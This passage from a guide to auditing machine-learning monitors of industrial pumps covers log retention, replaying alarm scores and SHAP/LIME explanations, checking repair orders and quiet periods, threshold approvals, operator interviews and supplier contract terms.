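The readings take up 276 megabytes a day, or about 100 gigabytes a year before compression. Storing a separate 8-byte timestamp with every reading would double that. The 876,000 yearly scores add less than half a gigabyte, even allowing 500 bytes each for the score, errors and versions. Storage cost is therefore no reason to log only alarms.

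Keeping hourly averages instead of raw readings would cut the 100 gigabytes to 28 megabytes. An auditor could still recompute every score, but could not tell whether an average came from 3,600 readings or from three. Some data historians instead drop readings that differ little from the last one kept. If this shifted pump 37's average vibration by 0.1 mm/s, the replayed score could be 2.27 instead of 2.625.

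The six-month legal minimum for keeping records of some systems is too short for slow faults. In the earlier retraining example, wear built up unnoticed for 18 months. Three years of raw readings would take about 300 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The plant should keep a copy off the monitor's server, in a place where neither the developer nor the operators can edit it.

Storing all the data is harder for vehicles. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces as much data in 1.5 seconds as the pumps do in a day. A vehicle can save the full data from before and after each alarm, but it should also save randomly chosen stretches without alarms. Otherwise its log, like an alarm-only log, will leave out events the monitor missed.

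### Published audits

No audit of a machine-learning monitor for industrial equipment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest published cases are accident investigations of simpler warning systems and US audits of military maintenance. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, by Germany's federal audit office (the Bundesrechnungshof) and its counterparts in four other countries, includes a catalogue of audit questions. The catalogue covers algorithms in public administration, so a plant would have to add questions about sensors, alarms and repairs.

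The audit below has five steps. Someone who did not build the monitor and is not responsible for its results should carry it out, perhaps once a year and after any serious failure.

### Step 1: Replay a sample of alarms

The auditor picks 30 alarms at random, feeds the logged inputs to the logged model version, and compares the new scores and explanations with the originals. If one alarm record in ten were defective, a sample of 30 would include at least one defective record more than 95% of the time. Software can also recompute all 876,000 scores, since this needs no human judgement.

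A replayed score should match the logged score except for rounding. If a logged score of 2.625 replays as 2.1, the log may name the wrong model, or the stored readings may differ from those the monitor used. It is worse if the developer has overwritten the old model, because then nobody can replay the alarm.

Explanations are harder to reproduce because some methods use random samples. The table draws on the comparison of methods by Fung and colleagues.

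| Method | Random? | Needs the model's internals? | What to log besides inputs and model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | No | No | Expected values |
| Counterfactual replacement | No | No | Baseline |
| Saliency map | No | Yes | Time window explained |
| Integrated gradients | No | Yes | Time window and baseline |
| SHAP, LIME, LEMNA | Yes | No | Time window, random seed, samples drawn and settings; for SHAP, also the background data |

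To measure how much explanations can vary, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same prediction from the same model five times, each time drawing a new set of 100 background examples to stand in for missing inputs. With one neural network on a large credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. The datasets covered credit and health, so the rates for pump sensors may be quite different.

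More confusingly, LIME can show an input pushing a prediction up in one run and down in the next (*Green LIME*, 2025). An operator's display might first show high vibration as evidence for a fault and then as evidence against it.

Fixing the random seed helps but may not be enough to reproduce a result. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, SHAP's seed did not control all of its sampling. Software updates can also change results, so the log needs version numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) is a good example to follow. It lists the exact versions of Python, SHAP, LIME and the machine-learning library, and the commands that rerun the experiment.

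A repeatable explanation can still be a poor one. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the background data into clusters made SHAP much more consistent, but on the large credit dataset its top three inputs often differed from those obtained with the full data. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, found that standard LIME listed the same top inputs every time in six of 12 tests. When they changed its sampling to avoid combinations that network rules forbid, the average overlap between runs in those six tests fell from 1 to 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME drew its samples. SHAP and integrated gradients, run with fixed settings, gave identical results each time.

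If an explanation doesn't reproduce, the auditor should run the explanation method 20 times, as in the acceptance test. Suppose the display ranked vibration first. If vibration ranks first in 12 of the 20 runs, the method is unstable and the display should have shown a tie. If vibration never ranks first, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and the auditor should look for a wrong version or window. With only four sensors per pump, the plant can avoid most of these problems by grouping each sensor's readings, as ShaTS does, and computing exact Shapley values from a fixed baseline.

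### Step 2: Compare repair orders with the alarm log

Repair orders can reveal faults that the monitor missed. For each confirmed fault, the auditor looks for an alarm that came early enough to act on. Suppose the year's orders show 26 pump faults, of which 18 had a timely alarm. The monitor detected 69% of them. The score log then helps to explain the other eight:

- Three were diffuser faults, which the plant knew the monitor did not cover.
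- Two never pushed the score above the threshold.
- Two were on pumps that the monitor had stopped scoring.
- One raised an alarm 20 hours before the pump seized, too late to fit a new bearing.

The last five are bad results, because the plant relied on the monitor to detect those faults. Finding many orders that read only "pump fixed" is also a bad result, because nobody can tell from them what was wrong. The auditor should also look for alarms with no inspection or repair afterwards, since operators may have ignored them.

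Repair orders can give the wrong date or cause for a fault, so they need checking against other records. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) established each fault from operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records together, and treated no single source as definitive. Experts reviewed the ambiguous cases.

#### Repairs that remove the evidence

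A timely repair makes it harder to judge the alarm that prompted it, because the pump keeps running whether the alarm was right or wrong. The number of false alarms then depends on the counting rule. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts an alert as false if no failure follows within a set time. Under that rule, 18 alarms that each led to a timely repair would all be false, whereas none would be if every repair counted as a success. A model retrained on the first set of labels could learn to ignore real faults, while one retrained on the second could learn to repeat its mistakes.

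After a repair, the removed part is the best remaining evidence of whether the alarm was right. The technician should take a hand-held reading before the repair, mark the work order "replaced because of alarm", and send the old bearing to the workshop. If the workshop finds wear in 13 of 18 bearings replaced because of alarms, 72% of those alarms were right, though some of the worn bearings might have lasted for months more.

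The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the US military had no standard way to identify parts removed because of a forecast, and recommended creating one. The audit also found that the Air Force had a tool that counted such removals. *Military Readiness* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the services generally lacked measures for judging the results of predictive maintenance. By January 2026 the Navy had carried out GAO's recommendations to set such measures and monitor results, but those for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force remained open.

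### Step 3: Sample quiet periods

The auditor randomly picks 40 pump-weeks that had no alarms, which gives 6,720 hourly scores to check. Each hour should have a score that was computed from fresh readings and comes out the same on replay. Problems include missing hours, readings that never change, and an alarm suppression that should have ended weeks earlier.

Counting all the scores is also useful, but the auditor should break the count down by pump, because a total can hide pumps that the monitor never scored. With 100 pumps scored hourly, a log with 98% of a year's expected scores is missing 17,520, exactly the number that two pumps would produce, so the monitor may never have scored two of the pumps.

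In February 2022 a freight train derailed on flooded track near Traveston in Queensland. The rainfall sensor and camera at the local environmental monitoring station were both out of order. According to Mitchell (2025), a presentation on the findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the railway had no effective way to ensure that its control centre knew this. The ATSB's *Freight train derailment highlights the importance of serviceable environmental monitoring station equipment* (2025) stresses the need to keep such stations working. The station did not use machine learning, but an auditor who compared its rainfall record with that of a nearby weather station might have noticed the fault.

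### Step 4: Review threshold changes and approvals

The auditor compares the threshold stored with each score against the list of approved changes. Suppose the log shows a threshold of 2 until March, 2.4 until July and 2.8 since then, but the plant has an approval only for the threshold of 2. That is a bad result even if the monitor missed no faults. It is also a bad result if the developer both proposed and approved a change, or if a change went live without new seeded-fault tests. The same review should cover retraining, suppressions and overrides.

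Because the log contains every score, the auditor can also work out which alarms the monitor would have raised at the approved threshold. If one of them would have come two days before a pump seized, the plant probably lost that pump because of the unapproved change.

### Step 5: Interview the operators

The auditor separately asks several operators which faults the monitor covers, what they conclude when it raises no alarm, how they would know if it had stopped working, and who must respond to an alarm. The auditor then compares their answers with the test results. The result is bad if an operator believes the absence of an alarm rules out diffuser faults, or if the operator and the maintenance engineer each expect the other to respond.

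Both kinds of misunderstanding occurred at Traveston. Mitchell reports that the shift coordinator did not think monitoring flood alarms was part of the job. The trade publication Fully Loaded reports that staff took a cleared signal as evidence that the track was intact, although the area was known to flood.

Auditors also need to interview the developers. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, warns that a model's developers are almost never the people who own it in daily use, and that the owners may not communicate their requirements. For example, a developer might believe that the plant wants few false alarms when the maintenance engineer cares most about early warning.

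### When the supplier withholds the model

Suppliers have reasonable grounds for keeping a model secret. It may have taken years of data and labour to build, and a competitor could copy the file in seconds. An attacker with a copy could test false readings on it until some went undetected. The model may also hold information about the supplier's other customers, since CISA warns that process data used for training may remain in the model.

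An auditor needs access to the model to replay any alarm. A contract can usually grant enough access without giving the auditor the model file.

| Supplier's concern | Contract term | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model runs on a sealed server at the plant, and nobody can export it | Submit logged inputs and compare scores and explanations |
| Other customers' data | An independent expert inspects the training data under a confidentiality agreement and reports only the findings | Learn whether the data cover this type of pump at all loads |
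| Help to attackers | Only named people may run replays, and the server logs each one | Run every test the audit requires |
| Cost of support | The contract fixes the number of audit days a year, with extra days after an accident | Plan the yearly audit and investigate failures |

The supplier should keep every model version for as long as the plant keeps its logs, and give the plant a hash of each version's file. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file changes the code. The auditor can then confirm that a replay uses the right version without examining the model. An independent company should hold a copy of each version in escrow and release it if the supplier closes down or stops supporting the product.

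The sealed server must allow enough model runs for replay. With the settings that Hwang and colleagues used, one SHAP explanation could take about 100,000 runs, so a limit of 1,000 a day would make replay impractical. For saliency maps and integrated gradients, the supplier would also have to install software on the server to compute them.

CISA suggests further terms that help an auditor. Suppliers should list the product's software components and disclose where its models run. Plants should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and cloud contracts should specify what the customer may audit. A model on the supplier's cloud is the hardest to audit because the supplier can replace it without the plant noticing.

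Staff also have to know they have these rights. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* describes US government inspectors who had trouble getting an airline's safety data. Some of the inspectors did not know they could ask for it.
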